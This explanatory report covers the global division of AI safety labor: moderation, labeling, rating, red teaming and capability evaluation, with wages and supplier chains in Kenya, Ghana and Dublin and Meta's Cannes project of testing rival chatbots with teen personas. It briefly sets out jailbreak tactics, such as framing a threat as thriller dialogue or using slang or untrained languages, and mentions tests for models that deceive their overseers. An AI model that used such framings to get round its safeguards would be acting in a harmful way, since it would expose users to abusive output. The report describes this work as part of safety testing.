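# Where AI safety work is done: the global division of moderation, labeling, red teaming and evaluation

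## The tasks that make up AI safety labor and the firms that supply it

AI safety labor is paid human work that finds, labels, tests for or removes harmful output or content. Companies that build language models need this work because the models learn from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and the threats, slurs and abuse in that text can resurface in their answers. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean GPT-3's training text by hand. OpenAI, the developer of both systems, instead had people label a sample of bad text and trained an automatic filter on their labels. The labelers worked for another company in another country, as is common in this trade.

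### Five kinds of work

**Content moderation** is deciding whether material posted by users breaks a platform's rules. A moderator works through a queue of posts and decides whether to leave each one up, take it down, or pass it to someone with more authority. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, software removes many of the clear cases and sends people the ones it cannot settle. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example, since the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack.

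**Data annotation** is attaching labels or ratings to text, images or model answers so that developers can train or test a model on them. An annotator labels each item according to the guidelines, the client's written rules on what counts as harmful and how to label it. Much annotation is unrelated to safety in the sense used here. For example, the same suppliers label street scenes for self-driving cars.

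**Rating** is a type of annotation in which workers judge a model's own output. A rater reviews a prompt with one or more model answers, then scores or ranks the answers according to written instructions. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind raters preferred, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a moderator's decision, which affects a post, a rater's decision affects how the chatbot answers future users.

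**Red teaming** is trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US military exercises in which some of the army's own forces played the enemy, which in the Cold War was the Soviet Union, and then to AI through computer security. Red teamers get access to a model and some idea of which harms to look for, and they deliver a record of the prompts that worked and the resulting outputs. The same workers sometimes do both red teaming and rating. In an early project, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and also to assess the answers they got.

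**Capability evaluation** tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. An evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks and reports a measured result, which the developer can use to decide whether and how to release the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the main subjects as cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

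Red teaming and capability evaluation are easy to confuse because both involve asking a model for things it should not give. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes them clearly. A red-teaming exercise ends when harmful content appears. It does not show whether anyone could use the content, and it rarely includes a comparison with what the same person could do with an ordinary web search. A capability evaluation is supposed to address such questions. Neither can prove a model safe, since the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

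### One sentence, from label to attack

A batch of text that an AI company sends out for labeling might include the sentence "Tell your brother I know where he parks, and next time I won't brake."

The worker who opens it needs a scheme of categories, such as the one OpenAI's moderation team published in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how that scheme works. The scheme divides "violence" into three levels: neutral description, threats or support for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The sentence is a threat, so the worker picks the middle level and perhaps adds a label for harassment. But the same words could be dialogue from a crime novel. The paper raises this problem with the example "I will kill you", which gets a violence label under the scheme even though a reader of fiction might see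 nothing wrong with it. A worker who sees one line with no surrounding text cannot tell whether it is a threat or fiction, so the guidelines have to specify in advance how to label it.

The label then goes back to the company, where engineers use it and many others to train a filter. The filter assigns each text a probability of breaking each rule, and the training program adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called weights, to bring those probabilities closer to the workers' labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this sequence, from guidelines to human labels to trained model, as the traditional design of automated moderation. After enough examples, the filter will assign a high probability to threats that no worker has seen.

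In this design the filter learns from labels, not from the guidelines themselves, and it can learn the wrong lesson. An early version of OpenAI's filter scored the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues responded with 69,000 artificial examples that attached the same insults to groups of people and to harmless objects such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group alone would be enough for a hateful label. A standard measure of the filter's performance on hateful content, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. When the guidelines change, existing labels still reflect the old version, and *Policy-as-Prompt* notes that relabeling is often impractical.

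The filter also influences what workers read next. Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, involved hateful threats. OpenAI's team therefore chose some texts at random, some that the current filter scored as probably harmful, and some that it scored close to 50%, where it was least certain. Using the filter to select texts caught up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling, so annotators read a far higher proportion of harmful text than users send.

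The filter can also screen a chatbot's conversations. If a user asks for help wording the threat about the brother, the filter may block the request, or let it through and block the reply. Raters rank the chatbot's replies, and the developer trains the chatbot on those rankings. For this request, raters might see three replies: one that writes the threat, one that refuses in a single line, and one that refuses and asks what the quarrel is about. If their instructions put safety first and helpfulness second, most will rank the third reply highest and the first lowest.

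A red teamer then tries to get past these safeguards. When the direct request fails, the red teamer asks for a scene from a thriller in which a debt collector leaves a voicemail, or puts the request in slang or in a language the annotators never worked in. If the model produces a usable threat, the red teamer records the prompt and the reply, which can become new training material. Markov and colleagues did something similar when they had people probe their filter for phrases it had overlearned, then changed the training data to fix the problem.

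A capability evaluator wants to know whether a model can help with things most people cannot do alone, such as breaking into a well-defended network. The sentence would not interest the evaluator, because anyone can write a threat without a machine's help.

### Who works for whom

The contract chain behind this work usually looks like this:

AI or social media company → outsourcing firm or crowdwork platform → sometimes a further subcontractor → worker

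Guidelines, raw material, deadlines and money travel from left to right. Labels, scores and red-team records travel back.

The client, at the left-hand end of the chain, rarely employs the people at the other end or names the firms in between. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva (2026) traced these links for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, using press reports, union statements and company publications. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia used at least 30 suppliers of human data work between them. Amazon had 18, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. These are minimum figures because the search could find only relationships that had been made public. Twenty of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labor is done in poorer countries.

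Outsourcing firms, such as Sama and TELUS Digital, employ workers to carry out tasks for clients. The industry calls them business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, and many ran call centers or provided accounting or personnel services long before they labeled data for AI. Crowdwork platforms are websites that distribute tasks to workers whom they treat as independent contractors, usually for payment by the task or hour. Silva puts Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI in this group. On many platforms, workers earn nothing for a task unless the client accepts the result.

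Outsourcing firms and platforms also supervise workers differently: the firms use human managers, while platforms use software, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), a study by academics and members of the African Content Moderators Union. Of the 67 workers who answered a question about their workplace, 37 worked only on the firm's premises and three worked entirely from home. The union distributed the questionnaire through its own network, and nearly all the respondents who gave a location were in Kenya, so the figures describe one well-organized part of the industry. They are still consistent with the general pattern, in which outsourcing firms sell clients a supervised team and platforms sell access to a crowd of workers.

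Many suppliers do not fit neatly into either category. Silva counts Appen, an Australian company, as an outsourcing firm, while *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists it among the global microtask platforms, where people sign up as independent "work providers". Both descriptions are defensible, since Silva's category covers firms that contract workers as well as firms that employ them. Microsoft hosts its own task platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, and draws on Appen, Clickworker and others through it, so a single task can pass through two intermediaries' systems before reaching a worker. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) concludes that the whole arrangement is best understood as outsourcing and offshoring of the kind familiar from other global industries, with platforms as one part of longer supply chains. That seems right, and it explains why a supplier's label is a poor guide to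 a worker's legal position.

Workers often cannot tell which companies are behind their work. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) notes that Kenyan labelers on the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, a supplier to the largest technology companies. Some contracts describe the job as customer service. When Pidoux and colleagues asked workers which companies they had worked for, 15 of 68 ticked Facebook or Meta, and 11 of those 15 also ticked an outsourcing firm. Ownership adds to the confusion. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, which made it part-owner of a supplier that also worked for its competitors.

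Some safety labor does not go through the supply chain. Large developers employ their own red teams, and before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, mostly from computer security and from the departments that police online platforms. But Gillespie and colleagues see a growing effort to outsource red teaming to vendors, often overseas.

### Why social media moderation belongs in the account

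When a moderator deletes a post on Facebook, the decision also helps train an AI model. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. When the model is new and unsure, people make the final decision and the model learns from their answers. Meta says it uses every reviewer decision as training data. Its partner companies employed more than 15,000 reviewers in January 2022, which gives some idea of how much labeled material the system could produce.

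Meta concedes that reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them trivial or plainly harmless, and that a large share of those decisions did little to improve its software. Moderation yields useful training data when the platform sends difficult cases to people, much as OpenAI's team did with its uncertain samples.

OpenAI took the method from social media companies such as Facebook, which had already shown that a model could learn to detect hate speech from labeled examples. Perrigo found that from November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text snippets to label for the same purpose. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees in Kenya contributed to a detector that it later built into ChatGPT, and that their work also helped remove toxic text from training data. Sama was also moderating Facebook posts at the time. Two of the union members who wrote the African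 study with Pidoux did that job at Sama, and a third labeled data.

The overlap extends to individual workers. Of the 78 people in the African survey who identified as content moderators, 18 had also labeled data. In Dublin, one contractor does both content moderation and AI training for Meta, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university. Appen's *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models* advertises annotation, RLHF, red teaming and model evaluation together. Gillespie and colleagues point out that red teams look for much the same material as moderators, including graphic violence, hate speech, child abuse and self-harm. Capability evaluation overlaps least with moderation because it depends more on expert knowledge of fields like biology or network security than on judging what people post.

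Clients still write the rules. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation vendors and more on AI, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states that the company's own experts remain in charge of writing its policies. Writing and applying the rules are not entirely separate. OpenAI's researchers held regular sessions on items where outside annotators and the company's auditors disagreed, and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Still, the worker who decides whether the line about the brother is a threat or fiction typically applies a definition written at another firm, often in another country.

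## Where each kind of safety work is done

Content moderation and data annotation have spread across poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The best-documented case of routine red teaming comes from Dublin, and the best-known organizations that test for dangerous capabilities are in California and London.

### Moderation and annotation in poorer countries

Kenya's industry is the best documented, partly because workers there have sued, formed a union and talked to reporters. Sama, a California-based outsourcing firm that hired workers for both Meta and OpenAI, employed more than 3,000 people in the country, according to CBS News. Another outsourcing firm, Majorel, employed moderators for TikTok, including one of the union members who wrote the African study with Pidoux. Labelers' tasks vary widely. One Kenyan labeler told AFP about tracing the outlines of wounds in photographs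 of dead people to prepare the images for an AI system. 404 Media interviewed another who did the human work behind AI sex chatbots.

A client can move this work to another country quickly. When Meta decided to transfer its Facebook moderation in Nairobi from Sama to Majorel, 260 moderators lost their jobs. Foxglove (2025), a British campaign group that supported more than 180 of them in court, alleges that Majorel would not hire them for its new operation and that Meta left Kenya altogether after a judge ordered their contracts to stay in place. The Nairobi hub did close in 2023, and for some time Meta would not disclose where the work had gone.

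The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), working with the Guardian, traced the work to Accra, Ghana. About 150 moderators there review flagged material from Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, according to an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Bureau identified the employer as Teleperformance, a French multinational. eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana* names Majorel, which Teleperformance owns, so the work seems to have ended up with the same supplier in a different country. At least one of the Accra moderators had moved there from east Africa.

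Moderators in Colombia review queues of TikTok videos. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed some of them when TikTok had an estimated 100 million users in Latin America.

The evidence from the Philippines, India and Venezuela is mostly about data work in general. Silva notes that people in the Philippines have labeled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, says that hundreds of workers in India remotely kept the checkout running at Amazon Go shops, which appeared to be automated. The report also lists Venezuela among the countries where people do low-paid work for AI companies. None of this establishes that anyone in these three countries labels hate speech or tests chatbots, although it would be surprising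 if nobody did.

The broadest map covers Africa, where Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms involved in moderation and annotation. Ten of them had active operations, which together spanned 43 of Africa's 55 countries. *DATA4MODS*, an earlier release from the same collaboration, counted 78 outsourcing centers in 39 countries, including eight in Nigeria, the most of any country.

Both counts show where the firms have offices, not necessarily where people do safety work. The researchers drew on company websites and on what union members knew of the industry. The firms' clients include a car-parts maker, a bank and a supermarket chain as well as Google and Meta, and some offices describe all their work as call-center services. The map also misses the African labelers whom Sigma AI and Toloka hire remotely, without a local office, and the platforms through which two survey respondents had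 found work. It shows the industry's reach fairly well but doesn't reliably show which offices handle dangerous material.

Labor costs explain much of this geography. Pidoux and colleagues also cite government policy and historical ties, such as those between French companies and Madagascar. Kenya, for example, has promoted outsourcing as a way to reduce youth unemployment, which favors firms such as Sama and Teleperformance. Six of the 17 firms have their headquarters in Africa, more than in any other region, but their clients are mostly North American and European.

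### Chinese companies in Kenya

Chinese AI companies have built a less formal version of this trade. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarizes an investigation by Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West. Middlemen recruit Kenyans, many of them students, through Google Forms, organize the work in WhatsApp groups, and pay through M-Pesa, a mobile money service. Workers get no contract and often do not know which company they are working for. They label video in shifts of up to 12 hours, for as little as 700 Kenyan shillings (about $5.42).

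In a trial phase, applicants must classify up to 20,000 clips a day with 90% accuracy, and the middlemen may drop a whole team that misses its quota. The regular load is 26,000 clips a day, or less than two seconds per clip over a 12-hour shift with no breaks. Supervisors post performance rankings in the WhatsApp groups every day.

Nothing in the account connects these videos to safety, so this may be ordinary annotation, but it still bears on who can be held responsible for such work. Moderators at Sama knew who employed them and could name both Sama and Meta in court, whereas a student who deals only with a middleman on WhatsApp has no obvious company to complain about. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, told Rest of World that such supply chains make accountability nearly impossible.

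### Red teaming in Dublin

Covalen is an outsourcing firm in Dublin whose main client is Meta. It belongs to the recruitment company CPL, part of the Japanese group Outsourcing Inc. The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*, published in November 2025, put Covalen's workforce in Ireland at about 2,000. That is close to the roughly 1,800 people Meta employed there directly in April 2026, according to The Journal. Covalen's staff on Meta projects work in a Meta building.

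Some Covalen workers moderate posts on Meta's platforms. Others, with the job title "AI annotator", help train Meta's models and make up a large part of the business. When Covalen warned in April 2026 that 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 were in annotation. WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’* describes the affected workers as people who refine Meta's AI models.

The refining includes red teaming. In July 2025 The Journal reported that workers training Llama, Meta's family of language models, had to pretend to be suicidal or to have a sexual interest in children. They wrote the requests such a person might make, to train Llama not to help. One AI trainer for Meta, quoted by RMIT, spent "days on end" in these roles, which workers found distressing.

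A former Covalen annotator gave more detail in the Irish Examiner's *'AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online'* (2026). Over 14 months, the annotator wrote both prompts and responses on subjects that included suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child exploitation. So one person could write both the attack and the example answer, jobs that a textbook account of red teaming would separate. The annotator also said the work required thinking like a predator.

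Some of Covalen's workers are migrants. The annotator worried about colleagues on Irish employment permits, who have six months to find another job if they lose the one they came for. Working in a rich country like Ireland therefore does not guarantee a secure position in its labor market.

### The Cannes project

Covalen also managed a project, known internally as Cannes, in which contractors tested the chatbots of Meta's competitors. WIRED revealed the project in 2026, and The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* describes the findings in detail. Hundreds of contractors created accounts with birth dates that made them appear to be under 18. They then sent prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, and copied the replies into spreadsheets.

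In one round, which ended in August 2025, contractors put more than 45,000 prompts to the three products. The project was still active on April 21, 2026. WIRED examined one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many written as if by a child in crisis. Hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more eating disorders, and at least 239 sex or romance. Others dealt with drugs, profanity and racial slurs. The published accounts do not identify the city where the contractors worked, but Dublin is likely, since Covalen's Meta staff work there.

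Meta did not deny any of this. It told WIRED that testing chatbot responses in this way is "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make products safe and suitable for young users. It also said it does not train its own models on what it learns from competitors' chatbots. An internal Covalen document described the project as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking".

Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts and said that a long project run through accounts posing as children fell outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. She warned that in such a "governance gray zone" a company can use safety as an excuse for anticompetitive conduct. One contractor suspected that Meta was taking data from rivals to improve its own systems, and others feared that they might be generating or storing illegal material.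 Two lawyers who specialize in online speech looked at examples for WIRED and said the material was not illegal.

The three companies had not agreed to the tests. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) notes that OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing and that Character.AI prohibits false personas. Character.AI said the project had violated its terms, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said it had not approved the testing but could not tell from the available information whether the tests broke the rules (The Decoder, *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*).

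Meta can reasonably defend the fake accounts. A chatbot that treats minors differently will do so only when an account appears to belong to a minor, and few people would want real children to run the tests. Comparing products is also common. Contractors working on Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, compared its answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote Bard's to match or beat them.

The secrecy is harder to defend on safety grounds. In ordinary red teaming, the developer receives a record of the successful attacks and can fix the model. Meta did not tell its rivals about the tests, so they could not use the results to protect the teenagers on their services. Meta could still have used them to make its own chatbot safer, but the documents WIRED reviewed do not show what it did with the data. Few of the results are public. ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors* mentions one prompt, from a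 supposed high school student looking for cocaine, which the chatbot refused to answer. Google said its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies. Without a failure rate for each product, outsiders cannot judge how much anyone learned about safety from the project.

### Specialist evaluators in California and London

Capability evaluation happens much closer to the companies that build the models. Their own staff do much of it, and the leading American developers have their main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area.

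The best-known outside evaluators work near the developers or in London. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them or pursue hidden goals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body based in London, tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. These locations do not show how many evaluators work in each country, since staff can work remotely and developers can hire experts for a single project.

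Access is probably one reason for the clustering. An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and sometimes a version with its safeguards switched off, while the Cannes contractors needed only email addresses and a spreadsheet. Developers have good reasons to give this kind of model access only to a few organizations they trust.

Expertise also helps explain where the work is done, though less than it might seem to. Pidoux and colleagues argue that companies send work to Africa to save on wages and that the skills required have little to do with it. The five union members among them all have university degrees, in fields such as psychology and international relations. Such a background may well help someone judge a conversation about suicide, but a developer that needs to know whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work has to look for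 a virologist.

Data-work suppliers are also starting to sell specialist labor. Nieman Lab found dozens of recent job postings from companies including Appen and Scale AI that named journalists as preferred candidates. Such platforms pay people by the hour to label data, draft test prompts and check the accuracy of answers. If they recruit biologists and security researchers in the same way, specialist evaluation could become as dispersed as annotation. The need for access to unreleased models would then be the main reason to keep it near the developers.

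### Country, employer or type of risk

People in rich countries also do this work, including Covalen's Dublin staff and many workers in the United States, although the usual picture has poor countries supplying the workers and rich countries making the decisions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, including TELUS and GlobalLogic, and their jobs ranged from rating search results to evaluating chatbots. The two organizations count red teaming among such workers' tasks. They found poor conditions similar to those in the Global South and concluded that the industry is driving "a race to the bottom" in rich and poor countries alike.

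The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted those with the most to complain about. Country also still seems to matter a great deal. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed crowdworkers around the world and, Silva reports, found substantially worse conditions in the Global South than in the North, even when workers in the South did the same tasks for the same client equally well or better. American raters can be badly off and still be better off than Kenyans who do the same job.

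The employer is a better guide than the country to who makes the decisions. Covalen's annotators work in a Meta building in a wealthy European capital, but their employer is a supplier that Meta can replace. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of Google's global workforce consists of temporary workers, contractors and suppliers' employees, so its operations in rich countries are also divided between direct employees and other workers.

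Meta has also assigned data labeling to its own engineers, so even that line is not absolute. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes "open revolt" in a unit of 6,500 people after the company drafted elite engineers to label data. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". The episode suggests that labeling has low status wherever it is done, but that a company will still assign expensive staff to it when it sees a reason to.

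The type of risk has the most influence on where specialist work is done. Companies outsource tests for suicide, sexual content and hate speech to suppliers in rich and poor countries, since many people can recognize a bad answer on those subjects. They keep tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons closer to home, where the models and many of the experts are. The country mainly affects outsourced work, because it influences what a supplier pays and which laws protect its workers.

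### What no one can count

Estimates of the workforce vary widely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that the companies building the largest models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of data workers, but that too little information is public to establish the real number. AFP refers to millions of people around the world who feed information into AI models. Amazon advertises access to more than 500,000 contractors through Mechanical Turk, its crowdwork platform. These figures cover different groups, and none counts safety workers separately.

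A census of AI safety work would need information that companies keep secret. Silva notes that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation suppliers they used for their AI models. Tech Policy Press reports that Appen did not answer questions about the clients and purposes of some of its projects. Many suppliers could not answer such questions because their contracts limit what they may disclose, according to a Rest of World investigation quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025). Using a business database, Silva counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, and researchers have studied very few of them closely.

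Secrecy also distorts the map of where this work is done, because the places with the most evidence are those where workers have spoken out. Nigeria had more outsourcing centers than any other African country in the *DATA4MODS* count, but nobody who gave a location in the survey by Pidoux and colleagues was in Nigeria.

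## Prices, wages and employment terms along the contract chain

Most of what outsiders know about prices and pay in this industry comes from leaked billing records and payslips, and from documents that former workers obtained under European law.

### Why clients buy the work abroad

An hour of labeling costs far less in Nairobi than in California, and a client in California can send its files to either place. In CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, the Kenyan civil rights activist Nerima Wako-Ojiwa argues that companies could offer almost any pay and conditions in Kenya and still fill the jobs. CBS puts unemployment among young Kenyans as high as 67%, while Fairwork's 2025 assessment of Sama cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9% for people aged 15 to 24. The definitions probably differ, since official statistics usually count informal work, such as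 selling vegetables at the roadside, as employment. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, informal jobs made up 83.6% of Kenyan employment in 2018. On either unemployment figure, young Kenyans are short of the formal, regularly salaried jobs that outsourcing firms offer.

President William Ruto has offered technology companies financial incentives to come to Kenya. Kings Korodi, who co-founded a group that organizes data workers in Nairobi, says in Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that the state lags on labor protection because it is eager for outsourcing investment.

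Suppliers are in a weak position to negotiate higher prices. Tech Policy Press reports that Silva's study for SOMO found a data-work firm that earned 48% of its profits from one technology company. Large clients keep contracts with several suppliers at once and can choose among them.

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

OpenAI's project with Sama is a rare case where both the client's price and the workers' wages are public. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers.

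OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, to label text describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. Three of the workers said Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 a shift, a worker has just over two minutes for each, which is less than most people need to read 1,000 words once.

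OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The most junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, this came to at least $1.32 an hour, and up to $1.44 for those who beat all their targets. Quality analysts, who checked the labelers' work, could take home up to $2 an hour.

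Sama disputed much of this. It said it asked for 70 passages a shift, not 250, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, though it would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It also said the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders as well as the labelers' salaries. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

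*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) puts the average salary and benefits of an entry-level worker at Sama at $301 a month, or about $1.52 an hour over 22 nine-hour shifts. The $70 bonus raises this to roughly $1.87, or 15% of what OpenAI paid. Sama's point about overheads is fair, but the company did not disclose how the other $10.63 was divided among supervisors, premises, other costs and profit.

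Whether the pay was low by Kenyan standards depends on the comparison. Perrigo compared it with $1.52 an hour, then the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. Atkin and colleagues calculated that Sama's average pay was about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Kenya has no single minimum wage, so both can be right. Perrigo's figures are also after tax and exclude benefits such as health insurance, which makes them look lower when compared with an official minimum.

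In February 2022, Sama began a pilot for OpenAI that involved collecting sexual and violent images, and it delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document classified some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said it never wanted such material, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the images in question. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. Four employees said managers told them the work was canceled because TIME had just published an investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

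OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000. Most of the labelers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled that when Sama said it wanted to spare them such content, they answered that "it was a way to provide for our families."

### The cost of one usable label

A client cares less about the price of an hour than about the price of a label it can use:

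cost per usable label = hourly price × workers per item ÷ items per hour ÷ share accepted

In this illustrative example, only the hourly price of $12.50 comes from a real contract. Suppose three workers label each item so that the client can compare their answers. Each worker labels 60 items an hour, and the client accepts 90% of the results. At $12.50 an hour, a usable label costs 12.50 × 3 ÷ 60 ÷ 0.9, or about $0.69. At $40 an hour, an invented price for the same service in a richer country, it costs about $2.22. On an order of 100,000 usable labels, the cheaper supplier saves the client about $153,000.

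Sixty items an hour is much faster than anyone worked on the OpenAI project. At the pace the labelers reported, with the other numbers unchanged, a label would cost between $1.50 and $2.50. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, it would cost $5.36. The pace can therefore affect the cost of a label as much as the hourly price does, which gives clients and suppliers a reason to raise targets. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) cites a Ugandan annotator at Sama who said the daily target on a project had risen from 500 tasks to 800 since 2019. If the hours and the hourly price stay the same, that increase cuts the cost per task by 37.5%.

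Working faster can cost workers money. Former Sama employees told CBS News that if they finished a six-month contract in three months, they could go without work or pay for the other three. They also said Sama pushed them to work faster than clients required, which Sama denied.

The formula leaves out the cost of training workers, writing and revising the guidelines, and replacing workers who quit. It also counts every accepted label as correct. If all three workers misread a slang term in the same way, the client will see perfect agreement, accept the wrong label and train its filter on it.

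The formula also doesn't show who pays for rejected work. A client that buys hours from an outsourcing firm generally pays for bad labels as well as good ones. On a platform that pays only for accepted tasks, the worker bears that loss, so a 10% rejection rate reduces the worker's pay by 10%.

### What different workers earn

In August 2025 Sama set its lowest salary in Kenya at 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, according to Fairwork. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, recovered contracts from two employers. Two workers at Teleperformance had salaries of 30,000 and 36,000 shillings, while two moderators at Sama had 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000. Informal crews who label video for Chinese companies are paid the least, some as little as 45 cents an hour.

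American raters earn about ten times an ordinary Nairobi salary. RaterLabs, an Appen-owned company whose staff rate results for Google, used to pay a minimum of $10 an hour. In January 2023 it agreed to pay between $14 and $14.50, and the union AWU then negotiated a further raise for about 5,000 workers, according to *Google Contractors Get a Raise*. Google later ended its contract with Appen. Tech Policy Press links that decision to the pay demand, but the timing alone does not prove that the demand caused it.

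Credentialed experts work in a different labor market. Two contractors told Business Insider in 2026 (*Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code*) that they earned $280 per task for writing prompts and reviewing code for Anthropic through Snorkel AI, a data supplier. Each task took about an hour, though some needed further rounds of correction. This is coding work, not safety testing, but the rate gives an idea of what a developer will pay when few people can do a job.

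| Work | Reported pay | Approximate hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video labeling for Chinese firms, Kenya, 2025 | from 700 shillings a shift | $0.45 over 12 hours | The Decoder |
| Call-center and moderation work at Teleperformance, Kenya | 30,000–36,000 shillings a month | $1.19–$1.43 | Tighanimine and colleagues |
| Lowest salary at Sama, Kenya, 2025 | 30,805 shillings a month | $1.22 | Fairwork |
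| Text labeling for OpenAI at Sama, 2021–22 | $1.32–$2 an hour after tax | $1.32–$2 | Perrigo |
| Moderation at Sama | 60,000 shillings a month with allowance | $2.38 | Tighanimine and colleagues |
| Rating for Google at RaterLabs, United States, early 2023 | $14–$14.50 an hour | $14–$14.50 | *Google Contractors Get a Raise* |
| Expert coding tasks for Anthropic, 2026 | $280 a task | up to about $280 | Business Insider |

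The hourly figures converted from monthly salaries assume a 45-hour week and 129 shillings to the dollar. They are before tax and exclude bonuses and unpaid overtime, so they are accurate enough to distinguish the tiers but not to rank the Kenyan employers.

Sama told CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region. Naftali Wambalo, who used to work there, objects to a company deciding that a job worth $30 an hour in the United States is worth $2 in Kenya because Kenya is poor. Prices are lower in Nairobi than in an American city, but not ten times lower, so there is still a gap in living standards after adjusting for prices.

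A client can put a pay standard into its contracts with suppliers. Anthropic hires people for safety evaluation through data-work platforms. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks technology companies' terms, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic mentions standards those platforms must accept. The passage does not specify them, so workers could not use it to check whether their pay meets the standards.

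### Contracts that workers had to ask for

Tighanimine and colleagues obtained their contracts through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. The researchers argued that it also protects workers in Africa when their employer moves their data into or out of Europe. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama had offices in the Netherlands.

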